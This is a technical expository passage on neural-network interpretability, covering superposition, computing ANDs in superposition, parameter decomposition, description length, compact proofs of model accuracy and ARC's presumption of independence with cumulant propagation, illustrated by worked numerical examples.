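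These programs come from labelled strings, not from a transformer. They show that a task has a short program, but not that any particular network uses it. Labelling the strings with a network's answers would make the program describe that network's behaviour, but not its internal steps.

Decompilation could supply the missing connection. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs that ignore position and use only certain weights can compute the same functions as C-RASP programs, if the result of each step is rounded. One could therefore try to decompile a network, translate the result into C-RASP and use Kind2 to prove properties of it, though neither team has done this. The proof would hold for the program on inputs of every length, but for the network only where the two agree. The decompilation experiments checked agreement on random samples of inputs no longer than 150 tokens.

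## Choosing the units: superposition and description length

Decompilation multiplies out a transformer's weight matrices until only tokens and positions remain, so there is no need to interpret the hidden neurons. For a large language model, the resulting program would be far too long to read, so an explanation needs variables from inside the network. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many respond to several unrelated things.

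One possible reason is that the network's features lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. This happened in the rotated layer for hierarchical equality, where each neuron mixed two bits. That layer had two neurons for two bits, so undoing the rotation separated the bits. Superposition is harder because there are more features than neurons, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

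### Storing features

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small trained networks, which became known as toy models of superposition. A toy model compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter list of activations $h$ and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Suppose there are three features but only two activations. The columns of $W$ can point in three directions 120 degrees apart, with $b = 0$. Each feature then subtracts half of its value from the readings of the other two.

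| Input | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, −0.4, −0.4) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.5, 0) | (0.55, 0.1, −0.65) | (0.55, 0.1, 0) |

If only one feature is active, ReLU removes all the interference and the output is perfect. If two are active, they interfere with each other and the output has errors. The scheme therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

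A toy model only copies its input to its output, though. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) object in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that such models involve almost no computation. A useful layer has to combine features into new ones, for example by detecting that a text is in French and mentions a dog.

### Computing more ANDs than there are neurons

Hänni and colleagues study a task they call universal AND. The input has $m$ features, each 0 or 1, of which at most $s$ are active. The layer must compute the AND of every pair, which makes $m(m-1)/2$ outputs. The simplest solution gives each pair its own neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. Their construction uses far fewer neurons, $d$ in total:

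1. Connect each neuron to each feature at random. The weight is 1 with probability $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$ and 0 otherwise.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron's activation is then zero unless at least two of the features it reads are active.
3. To read off the AND of two features, average the activations of all the neurons that read both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each feature connects to each neuron with probability 0.1. (The formula for $p$ suits much larger networks and would give 0.48 here.) Each neuron receives input from about 100 features, and about 100 neurons receive input from both features in any given pair. The layer has to compute 499,500 ANDs, or about 50 for each neuron. If exactly three features are active, the average readout for a pair is as follows.

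| Active features in the pair | Other active features | Activation of a neuron that reads the pair | Average readout | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1, plus 1 if it also reads the other | 1.1 | 1 |
| one | 2 | the number of the others it reads | 0.2 | 0 |
| neither | 3 | nonzero only if it reads two or more of the others | 0.03 | 0 |

A neuron makes a wrong contribution only when it also reads other active features. Averaging over 100 neurons keeps the readout close to these values. In the second row, the chance that random wiring pushes the readout above one half is less than one in ten million. Sparsity is essential, because with 20 active features instead of three, the average in the second row would be 1.9, larger than the readout for a correct "yes" in the first row.

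The meaningful variables in this network are the averages over overlapping groups of neurons. The individual neurons have no useful meaning, because each one detects that at least two of about a hundred arbitrary features are active.

Hänni and colleagues count an AND as computed if a fixed weighted sum of activations, plus a constant, is within $\varepsilon$ of the right answer on every permitted input. They prove that the necessary layer width grows only as a power of $\log m$ if each input feature has its own axis. If the inputs are in superposition, reading them adds interference and the layer has to be wider.

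| Task | Sufficient width, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|
| All ANDs, inputs on separate axes | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| All ANDs, inputs in superposition | $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$ in the theorem, $m^{2/3}$ in the abstract |
| A circuit of many layers with $m$ gates each | $m^{2/3}s^2$ |

The two exponents in the second row don't match, and a rough estimate supports $2/3$ for this construction. A neuron reads about $m/\sqrt{d}$ features, each with an error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the errors have random signs, they add up to about $\sqrt{m}/d^{3/4}$, which is small only if $d$ is much larger than $m^{2/3}$. For a million features, $m^{2/3}$ is 10,000 neurons, while $\sqrt{m}$ is 1,000.

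A network doesn't even have to learn these ANDs. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases already contains all of them. One can read off the AND of two features by adding the activations of the neurons whose weights for both features have the same sign and subtracting those of the others. A researcher could therefore find a direction for "in French and mentions a dog" in a network that never uses this combination. Hänni and colleagues conclude that successfully probing for a feature may be weak evidence that the network uses it, and they extend this warning to features found by sparse autoencoders.

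### Correcting errors so that layers can be stacked

The readouts of 1.1 and 0.2 in the example are good enough for a single layer. If the next layer uses them as inputs, it adds its own errors, and the total error can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correction layer after each layer of ANDs.

The correction layer reads every feature and writes it to a random set of about $\sqrt{d/s}$ neurons, with random signs. Without interference, each neuron would receive a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1. The layer restores that number by rounding. Two ReLUs are enough to round values between 0 and 1:

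$$\mathrm{round}(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac13\big) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac23\big).$$

This function turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.9 into 1, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The full version is a staircase from −2 to 2. It fails if the interference exceeds one third, or if so many active features share a neuron that their sum falls outside the staircase. Both problems are rare as long as $m$ is at most about $d^{1.5}$. A network of width about $m^{2/3}s^2$ that alternates AND layers with correction layers can carry out a circuit of depth $L$ in $2L$ layers, on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which the circuit stays sparse.

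If language models correct errors in this way, small changes to their activations should have almost no effect, and larger ones should have a sudden effect. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 that found such plateaus as weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions later evidence, also from perturbing activations, that large language models correct errors for specific features. Plateaus alone don't show which features are being corrected, so they support the general idea of error correction more than the particular construction.

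### Limits on compression

The result that width grows only with $\log m$ doesn't count the readouts, so it doesn't show that superposition is almost unlimited. Universal AND is a single fixed function, and the readout vector, which isn't part of the layer, specifies which pair's AND to read. But in a deep network, a layer has to pass particular ANDs to the next one.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) count the bits needed in the weights. They require inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition, and the architecture must be able to compute any chosen list of $m'$ ANDs given the right weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to identify the list.

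Suppose a network computes a list of a million ANDs, each of two features out of a million. There are about $5\times10^{11}$ possible pairs, so each AND takes about 39 bits to specify and the whole list takes about 39 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, the network needs at least 4.9 million weights. A square matrix with that many weights has about 2,200 rows, so a network with one such matrix needs about 2,200 neurons.

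Adler and Shavit prove that, in general, the weights need at least on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits, so a network with a constant number of bits per weight needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons. The bound holds for any activation function, even if some errors are allowed. They also construct error-free networks that nearly match it, using on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons when the number of active features stays constant. This lowers the exponent of $m'$ from $2/3$ to $1/2$.

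$d$ neurons can compute at most about $d^2/\log d$ features, but they can store a number of features that grows exponentially with $d$. The number of features a network can store is therefore a poor guide to the number it can compute, which Adler and Shavit argue is well estimated by the parameter count.

These bounds hide constants that matter in practice. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate the constants for one part of the problem. Features have random directions in $d$ dimensions, and a separate threshold unit for each pair adds the readings of the two features. The sum is roughly 0, 1 or 2, so the natural threshold is 1.5. The formulas are for very large $m$ and $s$, but for a million features with 10 active at a time they give these dimensions:

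| Requirement | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors close to zero | 2,580 | 1,520 |
| Every output right with high probability | 2,190 | 1,370 |

The first requirement is stricter because units share readings. One unusually bad reading can cause errors in many ANDs at once, so the average number of errors can be high even if most inputs produce none. When the number of active features is tiny compared with the total, the strictest requirement in the table eventually needs eight times as many dimensions as the loosest. For these numbers, the ratio is less than two. The table shows how many dimensions the stored features need; it doesn't show a saving in neurons, since every AND has its own threshold unit.

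### What trained networks learn

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a small test in which 50 neurons have to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Their network did better than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition.

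Bhagat and colleagues instead traced the advantage to a connection that carried the input past the neurons, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) recount in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. The connection mixed some of the other inputs into each target, and the network exploited the mixture. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the connection and trained with the usual squared error, the network learned half of the functions and ignored the others.

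They then trained the network on the fourth power of the error. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on half of the functions and none on the rest, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, so ignoring half of the functions gives a lower loss. The average fourth power is 0.5 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, so learning all of them imperfectly gives a lower loss. The trained network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of them.

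Its method resembles the one Hänni and colleagues proposed. Each input activates a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, and the output weights approximately invert the input weights. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activations produced by one input onto the codeword neurons of another. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the strongest output was the one that matched the codeword. They also rebuilt the network from the list of codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for the others, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the original. Codewords are therefore much better variables for this network than neurons are, though the 13% increase in loss means the description is incomplete.

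In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on universal AND itself and got a different result. The main experiments used 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, but these were typically about 0.1 and −0.25 instead of 1 and 0. Every neuron therefore depended on every input and contributed to every output.

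For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to their two weights. The table gives each class's activation for the four possible combinations of the two inputs, and the factor by which the readout multiplies that activation before summing. It leaves out the other inputs and uses a bias of 0.05.

| Weights for the two inputs | On (0,0) | On (0,1) | On (1,0) | On (1,1) | Factor in the readout |
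|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −4 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Readout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

Newgas presents this solution as matching none of the theoretical constructions. It does differ from the sparse one, but it has the same readout that Hänni and colleagues used for random weights, adding the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracting the others. The result seems to favour their second construction over their first, and Newgas estimates that the dense version is more accurate at the sizes tested. With 10 or more active inputs, however, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs.

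Small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but how they do so depends on the task and the loss. Language models are trained on a different loss from any of these networks, and their features are not known in advance. The theory gives researchers reason to expect overlapping units but does not identify which ones a given network uses.

### The shortest description

One way to choose the units is to use the minimum description length principle, according to which the best description of some data is the shortest. Braun and colleagues apply it to the weights of a network. They note that a neuron-by-neuron account is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. They look for a set of mechanisms that lets them describe the few in use on each input with as few bits as possible.

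Suppose a network has 100 components and three are in use. There are

$$\binom{100}{3} = \frac{100\cdot 99\cdot 98}{6} = 161{,}700$$

ways to choose three, so naming them takes $\log_2 161{,}700 \approx 17.3$ bits. A list that says "on" or "off" for each component would take 100 bits. The description must also say what the three components do, which takes more bits if they are complicated.

Counting the bits needed to describe each component prevents a trivial answer. If the whole network is a single component, naming it takes no bits, but describing it takes as many as before. At the other extreme, every weight could be a component. Each would be very simple, but if an input needed 1,000 out of 10,000 weights, naming them would take almost 4,700 bits. The best units are larger than a single weight and smaller than the whole network.

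### Splitting the weights into components

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method of Braun and colleagues, searches for such units by gradient descent. Each component $P_c$ is a set of weights as large as the whole network, though most of its entries may be zero. It can therefore include parts of several neurons or several layers. For instance, Braun and colleagues expect the knowledge that the sky is blue to correspond to one such component, even if it involves neurons throughout the network. APD trains the components to meet three conditions:

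- **They add up to the network.** The sum $\sum_c P_c$ should equal the original weights $\theta^*$. Braun and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it concerns the weights, whereas faithfulness in the sense used so far concerns the steps of a computation.
- **Few are in use on any one input.** APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for the output. It keeps the most important ones, runs the network with only these, and trains them to reproduce the original output.
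- **Each is simple.** APD penalises the total rank of the weight matrices in the active components. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction. Since rank changes in whole steps, APD uses a smooth substitute that gradient descent can reduce.

The toy model with three features in two activations shows what the conditions require. Its weights are the sum of three components, each with one nonzero column:

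$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&-\frac12&-\frac12\\[2pt]0&\frac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\[2pt]0&0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&-\frac12&0\\[2pt]0&\frac{\sqrt3}{2}&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0&-\frac12\\[2pt]0&0&-\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

On the input (0.8, 0, 0), the first component alone gives (0.8, 0, 0), the same output as the full network, so the other two are not in use. Each component has rank one and the full matrix has rank two, so on sparse inputs the three components give a shorter description than the whole matrix. This holds even though their directions overlap and neither activation belongs to a single feature.

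Different computations can produce the same output, so matching only the output would leave APD with the same problem as earlier tests. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the reduced network to reproduce some of the hidden activations.

They tested APD on three small networks and report that it found the known mechanisms with a small error. In a toy model of superposition, it found one component per feature. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, it found one component per function, and again when they extended that network over several layers. The last result is promising because methods that study one layer at a time can't easily find mechanisms that span several.

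But the second network was the one that turned out not to compute in superposition, so APD's success on it is poor evidence that APD can decompose such computation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their own network as a better test, since they know most of the right answer.

Braun and colleagues wanted to improve APD's attributions and reduce the amount of computation it needed and its sensitivity to training settings. APD did not yet scale beyond toy networks, but a later method called VPD does, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies it to a language model. VPD limits the rank of its subcomponents directly, identifies those that are causally important on each run, and has a penalty related to how often they are important. The paper describes these as stand-ins for what researchers want. Even when few weights are in use, the computation may take a long time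 to describe, because a few simple components can interact in complicated ways through the network's nonlinear steps.

### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Description length applies to activations as well as weights. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector by listing which features in its dictionary are active and how strongly. Training usually rewards sparsity (having few active features), which is not quite the same as having a short description.

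Suppose one dictionary has 100 features and uses three of them to describe a typical input. Another has 10,000 features, including many combinations such as "French text about dogs", and uses only two. The second is sparser, but naming two features out of 10,000 takes 25.6 bits, compared with 17.3 for three out of 100. A description must also state how strongly each feature is active, and the second dictionary requires one fewer of these strengths. Which description is shorter therefore depends on how precisely the strengths must be stated.

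| Bits per strength | 3 features out of 100 | 2 features out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29.3 | 33.6 |
| 8 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 57.6 |

Describing the dictionary also takes bits. If each feature is a list of 512 numbers of 8 bits, the small dictionary takes 0.4 million bits and the large one takes 41 million. Spread over a million inputs, that adds 0.4 bits per input to the small dictionary's total and 41 to the large one's, which makes the small dictionary better in every row. Over a billion inputs, the addition is negligible. A full comparison would also count the bits needed to correct each dictionary's reconstruction errors.

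Even the shortest description of the activations may not explain how the network uses them. Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. A compact dictionary provides candidate variables for an explanation, but researchers still have to test by intervention whether the network uses them.

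### The choice of language

The number of bits per strength is part of a coding language, the set of conventions for writing descriptions. Changing the language can reverse a conclusion, as it did between the first and last rows of the table. It can also determine whether a short explanation exists. Parity takes one line in an ordinary programming language, but C-RASP can't express it. Finding the most frequent letter takes three lines in D-RASP because averaging over positions is one of its basic operations.

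A classical result shows that the choice of programming language matters little for very long descriptions. The shortest programs for the same output in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. For a single network, though, the constant may be larger than the whole explanation. Also, a person who doesn't know what a Fourier transform is gains little from a program that calls one.

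Gauderis and colleagues define description length as the sum of an objective term for the network's structure and a subjective term for the reader's interpretation of what its components mean. They prove that this sum is never less than the length of the shortest possible description of the same explanation. A low total therefore guarantees that a short description exists, but a high total doesn't rule one out, because someone may have divided the network badly.

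A proposal from 2026 makes short descriptions the definition of explainability. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows carry the names of operations on some kind of data. A program implements the algorithm if one can obtain the program by replacing each name with a smaller program. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor has an arrow for "take the remainder", and different programs may compute the remainder differently. Seiller concedes that a network's full list of matrices is already an algorithm in this sense, but an uninformative one. The proposal therefore requires the algorithm $A$ to be much smaller than the program $P$:

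$$\mathrm{size}(A) \le f(\mathrm{size}(P)), \qquad \text{where } f(n)/n \to 0 \text{ as } n \to \infty.$$

For example, $f(n)$ could be $\sqrt{n}$, although Seiller leaves the choice open. A program that meets the condition has a "succinct algorithm", which Seiller regards as a strong form of explainability for a neural network.

Seiller states that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as programs get larger. This is because there are too few short descriptions. With $f(n)=\sqrt{n}$, a 10,000-bit program has a succinct algorithm only if that algorithm is at most 100 bits long. Fewer than $2^{101}$ algorithms are that short, compared with $2^{10{,}000}$ possible programs of 10,000 bits.

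This argument works only if each algorithm leads to one program, or at least to few. The definition doesn't ensure that, because it allows any program to replace the name of an operation. An algorithm could consist of a single arrow called "compute the output", and replacing that name with the whole network would satisfy the definition. Every network would then have a succinct algorithm that explains nothing. Seiller's comparison with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, assumes a fixed procedure for turning algorithms into programs. The definition needs the same assumption, which amounts to agreeing on a list of basic operations before measuring anything.

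With that repair, the result implies that a network with arbitrary weights almost certainly has no short explanation, but trained networks don't have arbitrary weights. The network with 50 neurons has 10,000 weights, but a list of codewords and three numbers reproduces most of its performance. The list can be short too. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned codewords with ones designed to overlap as little as possible, the loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network, so the particular choice of codewords carried little information.

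## Explanations judged by proofs and by estimates

A short description of a network should save work. For example, someone who knows how a network finds the largest of four numbers should be able to say how often it succeeds without trying every combination. Explanations can therefore also be judged by whether they let people or computers establish more about the network's behaviour with less computation, through either a proof or a good estimate.

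### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn explanations into proofs about accuracy. Each proof uses a verifier, which is a program that takes a network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ and returns a number. Whoever writes the verifier must show, once and for all possible weights, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy $\alpha$:

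$$V(\theta,\pi) \le \alpha(\theta).$$

This property, soundness, must hold even if the explanation is false. A false explanation can make the guaranteed accuracy lower than necessary, but never higher than the network's true accuracy. The record of the verifier's run, together with the argument for soundness, is a proof that this network is at least that accurate. Nearly all of the proof's length comes from the run, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations. The goal here is a short proof, whereas description length measures the explanation and the corrections it needs.

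Two verifiers can work without any explanation of the network. One always returns 0, which is a true but vacuous lower bound on accuracy. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, which takes an enormous amount of computation for any realistic network. A good explanation should let a verifier get close to the exact accuracy with much less computation.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

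Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP, and they got 99.92% of inputs right on average. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs.

The explanation is that the last position attends mostly to large numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If a head followed this pattern exactly, it would distribute its attention like this:

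| Input | Attention to each number |
|---|---|
| 20, 23, 25, 22 | 0.2%, 7.6%, 90.0%, 2.2% |
| 24, 24, 25, 24 | 15.5%, 15.5%, 53.4%, 15.5% |

Even in the second case, the hardest the task allows, the largest number receives more than half of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the last token's direct effect on the output, which bypasses the head.

The structure of the attention head allows a first shortcut. Pick a wrong answer and compare its score with that of the right answer. If we ignore order, the difference has the same sign as a sum with one term for each position, and once the last number is fixed, each term $f$ depends only on the number at that position. For the input 25, 20, 23, 22, this sum is

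$$f(25)+f(20)+f(23)+f(22) = \tfrac12\big[f(25)+2f(20)+f(22)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(25)+2f(23)+f(22)\big].$$

The two brackets on the right belong to the inputs (25, 20, 20, 22) and (25, 23, 23, 22). If the network gets both of those right, both brackets are negative, so it also gets the mixed input right. The verifier therefore only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This cuts the number of cases from the order of $64^4$ to the order of $64^3$, and multiplying out the weight matrices in advance saves more. The verifier guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average with about four million times fewer operations. It loses a few percentage points because it assumes the least favourable order and does not certify an input if any of the simpler inputs fails.

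Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by treating parts of the computation separately and using the worst case for each. For example, the verifier can find the direct route's most harmful effect across all possible last numbers, then assume that effect in every case.

Adding separate minimums loses information when two parts depend on the same number. Suppose one part contributes 0 for number A and 10 for number B, while another contributes 10 for A and 0 for B. The total is always 10, but the two minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues fix this with the "mean+diff trick", which moves the second part's average for each number into the first part before taking the minimums. In this example, that brings the bound back to 10.

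| Proof strategy | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Assume the worst about separate parts, with the trick | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, without the trick | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| With the trick, and attention scores simplified to one main direction | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |

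The last column shows how many numbers one would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions were right. A proof that checks every input uses no assumptions, so one still needs a score for each of 64 answers on each of $2^{24}$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They conclude that compact proofs both require and provide understanding. The large steps in the table support this, but the small ones don't, because the last strategy leaves the fewest dimensions unexplained without saving any computation at this size. The proofs also gave no qualitatively new insight into these networks.

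There is better evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. The last strategy assumes that attention scores vary only with the size of the number attended to. This is nearly true, since the component that varies with size is about 620 times larger than the next, but some networks fit the assumption better than others. Among proofs of the same type, the networks that fit it better got tighter bounds, though the correlation was moderate ($R^2 = 0.41$ where it was clearest).

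Such a proof is like an extreme form of ablation in which the unexplained parts of the network take their most harmful possible values. Errors that happen to cancel, which made causal scrubbing misleading, therefore can't raise the bound. But a tight bound is evidence for an explanation only if the verifier would have needed more computation to reach it without the explanation.

### Structureless error

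Worst-case assumptions make a proof's bound much looser when the proof makes several approximations in a row. The attention scores in these transformers come from multiplying four matrices. Simplifying the final product causes only a small error. But if a proof simplifies each of the four matrices first and then assumes that their small errors combine as badly as possible, its error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting guarantee is vacuous.

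Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. When they take out the part of each matrix they understand, the rest looks like noise, and they know of no structure that limits how the noise in one matrix combines with the noise in the next. Multiplying the matrices out avoids the problem but uses up the computation they wanted to save.

Suppose a hundred errors of 0.01 affect a network's output, with random signs. Their sum is typically about 0.1, but at worst it is 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost certainly choose it, yet a proof based only on the size of the errors cannot rule out a failure on that input.

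Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why errors in a network don't build up. If so, people could understand a network quite well and still have no short proof of its accuracy.

### Extending compact proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. The networks' task generalises modular addition. In the main example, a network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the result of combining them. Two earlier papers had studied such networks and proposed different algorithms.

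Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure in the weights that both papers had missed. In their idealised version of the network, the score of an answer $z$ for inputs $x$ and $y$ depends only on the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, where $x^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $x$. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when $z$ is correct. The correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer is therefore the same on all 14,400 inputs, so the verifier needs to compute it only once. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones, and counts the network as correct on an input if a difference that large could not overturn the lead.

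This verifier was three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations alone. That favours the new explanation, but a low bound is weaker evidence than a high one, because a crude proof of a correct explanation can also give a low bound. The same uncertainty applies to the other 55% of the networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also mention work by Yip and colleagues on modular addition, which treats the network's ReLUs as performing numerical integration and uses this to bound the error in linear time.

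These proofs are laborious because a person has to design a verifier for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a general verifier could use a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that it describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features. The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. If the crosscoder's description of the previous layer is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, the error at layer $l$ satisfies

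$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

Here $K_l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can stretch the difference between two inputs, and $\delta_l$ is the error added by predicting that layer's activations from the crosscoder's features. If every layer has $K_l=2$ and $\delta_l=0.1$, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, and 102 after ten. Current crosscoders give vacuous bounds for a full model but non-vacuous bounds within a single MLP layer.

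Even a failed proof can show where an explanation falls short. Part of $\delta_l$ arises because several features affect the same neuron, so their joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. *Interactions between crosscoder features* turns this part into a training penalty and tests the penalty on a story-writing language model with 33 million parameters. The test kept only the strongest feature at each neuron of the second layer. An ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the performance that its full description recovered, compared with 63% for one trained with a moderate penalty. A stronger penalty made the full description considerably worse.

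In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and success on new data. They conclude that compact proofs take many of these standards into account and are a promising approach. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs, so this isn't an independent endorsement. They find that simplicity is among the standards the field neglects most, and proof length gives a way to measure it. But the successful proofs so far concern small networks with tasks that people can specify completely.

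### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, funded the work of Gross and colleagues but now treats structureless errors differently. ARC assumes the errors are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, rather than assuming they combine in the worst way. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out to formalise this assumption, called the presumption of independence, in 2022. For the hundred errors of 0.01, it gives a typical total of 0.1, which is an estimate with no guarantee.

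Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the presumption of independence by estimating what fraction of whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. A reasonable starting assumption is that even and odd are equally likely and that the result for one number doesn't help predict the result for another, so the estimate is one half. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers at random and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors. Ordinary sampling would change the estimate to 52%. Under the presumption of independence, the 20 cases above the expected 500 don't change the estimate for the unchecked numbers, so the overall estimate rises by only $20/2^{30}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

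ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic", roughly, if it follows from the structure of the computation rather than from the assumption that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. ARC concedes that it has no clear definition of the word.

Presuming independence can give a badly wrong estimate. Let $x$ be a standard Gaussian variable. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ each have an average of 0.40, so presuming independence gives an average of 0.16 for their product. The product is always 0, because one of the two is always 0. Pointing out that both depend on the same $x$ corrects the estimate. ARC believes that whenever such an estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that someone could point out. In this approach, an explanation is advice that supplies such reasons to an estimator.

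### Estimating one layer at a time

Cumulant propagation applies this idea to a neural network. It estimates the distribution of each layer's activations without running any inputs through the network. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which it propagates from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution differs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero.

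A weight matrix $W$ poses no difficulty, since it turns averages $\mu$ into $W\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^\top$ exactly. The nonlinear step requires an approximation. If the value $z$ entering a ReLU were Gaussian, with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output would be

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

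where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$.

Consider the difference network for XOR, with $g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, but with independent Gaussian inputs instead of bits. Add one more neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_1+g_2-1)$. We can estimate its average activation in four steps:

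1. The difference $a-b$ has average 0 and variance 2, so $g_1$ and $g_2$ each have average 0.5642 and variance 0.6817.
2. One of the two is always 0, so their covariance is $-0.5642^2 = -0.3183$.
3. The value entering the last neuron has average $2(0.5642)-1 = 0.1284$ and variance $2(0.6817)-2(0.3183)=0.7268$.
4. Treating this value as Gaussian, the formula gives 0.408.

The exact answer is 0.399. The table shows how the estimate depends on which cumulants we track.

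| What the estimate tracks | Estimated average activation |
|---|---|
| Averages only | 0.128 |
| Variances too, presuming $g_1$ and $g_2$ independent | 0.533 |
| Their covariance too | 0.408 |
| The third-order cumulant of their sum too | 0.400 |
| Exact value | 0.399 |

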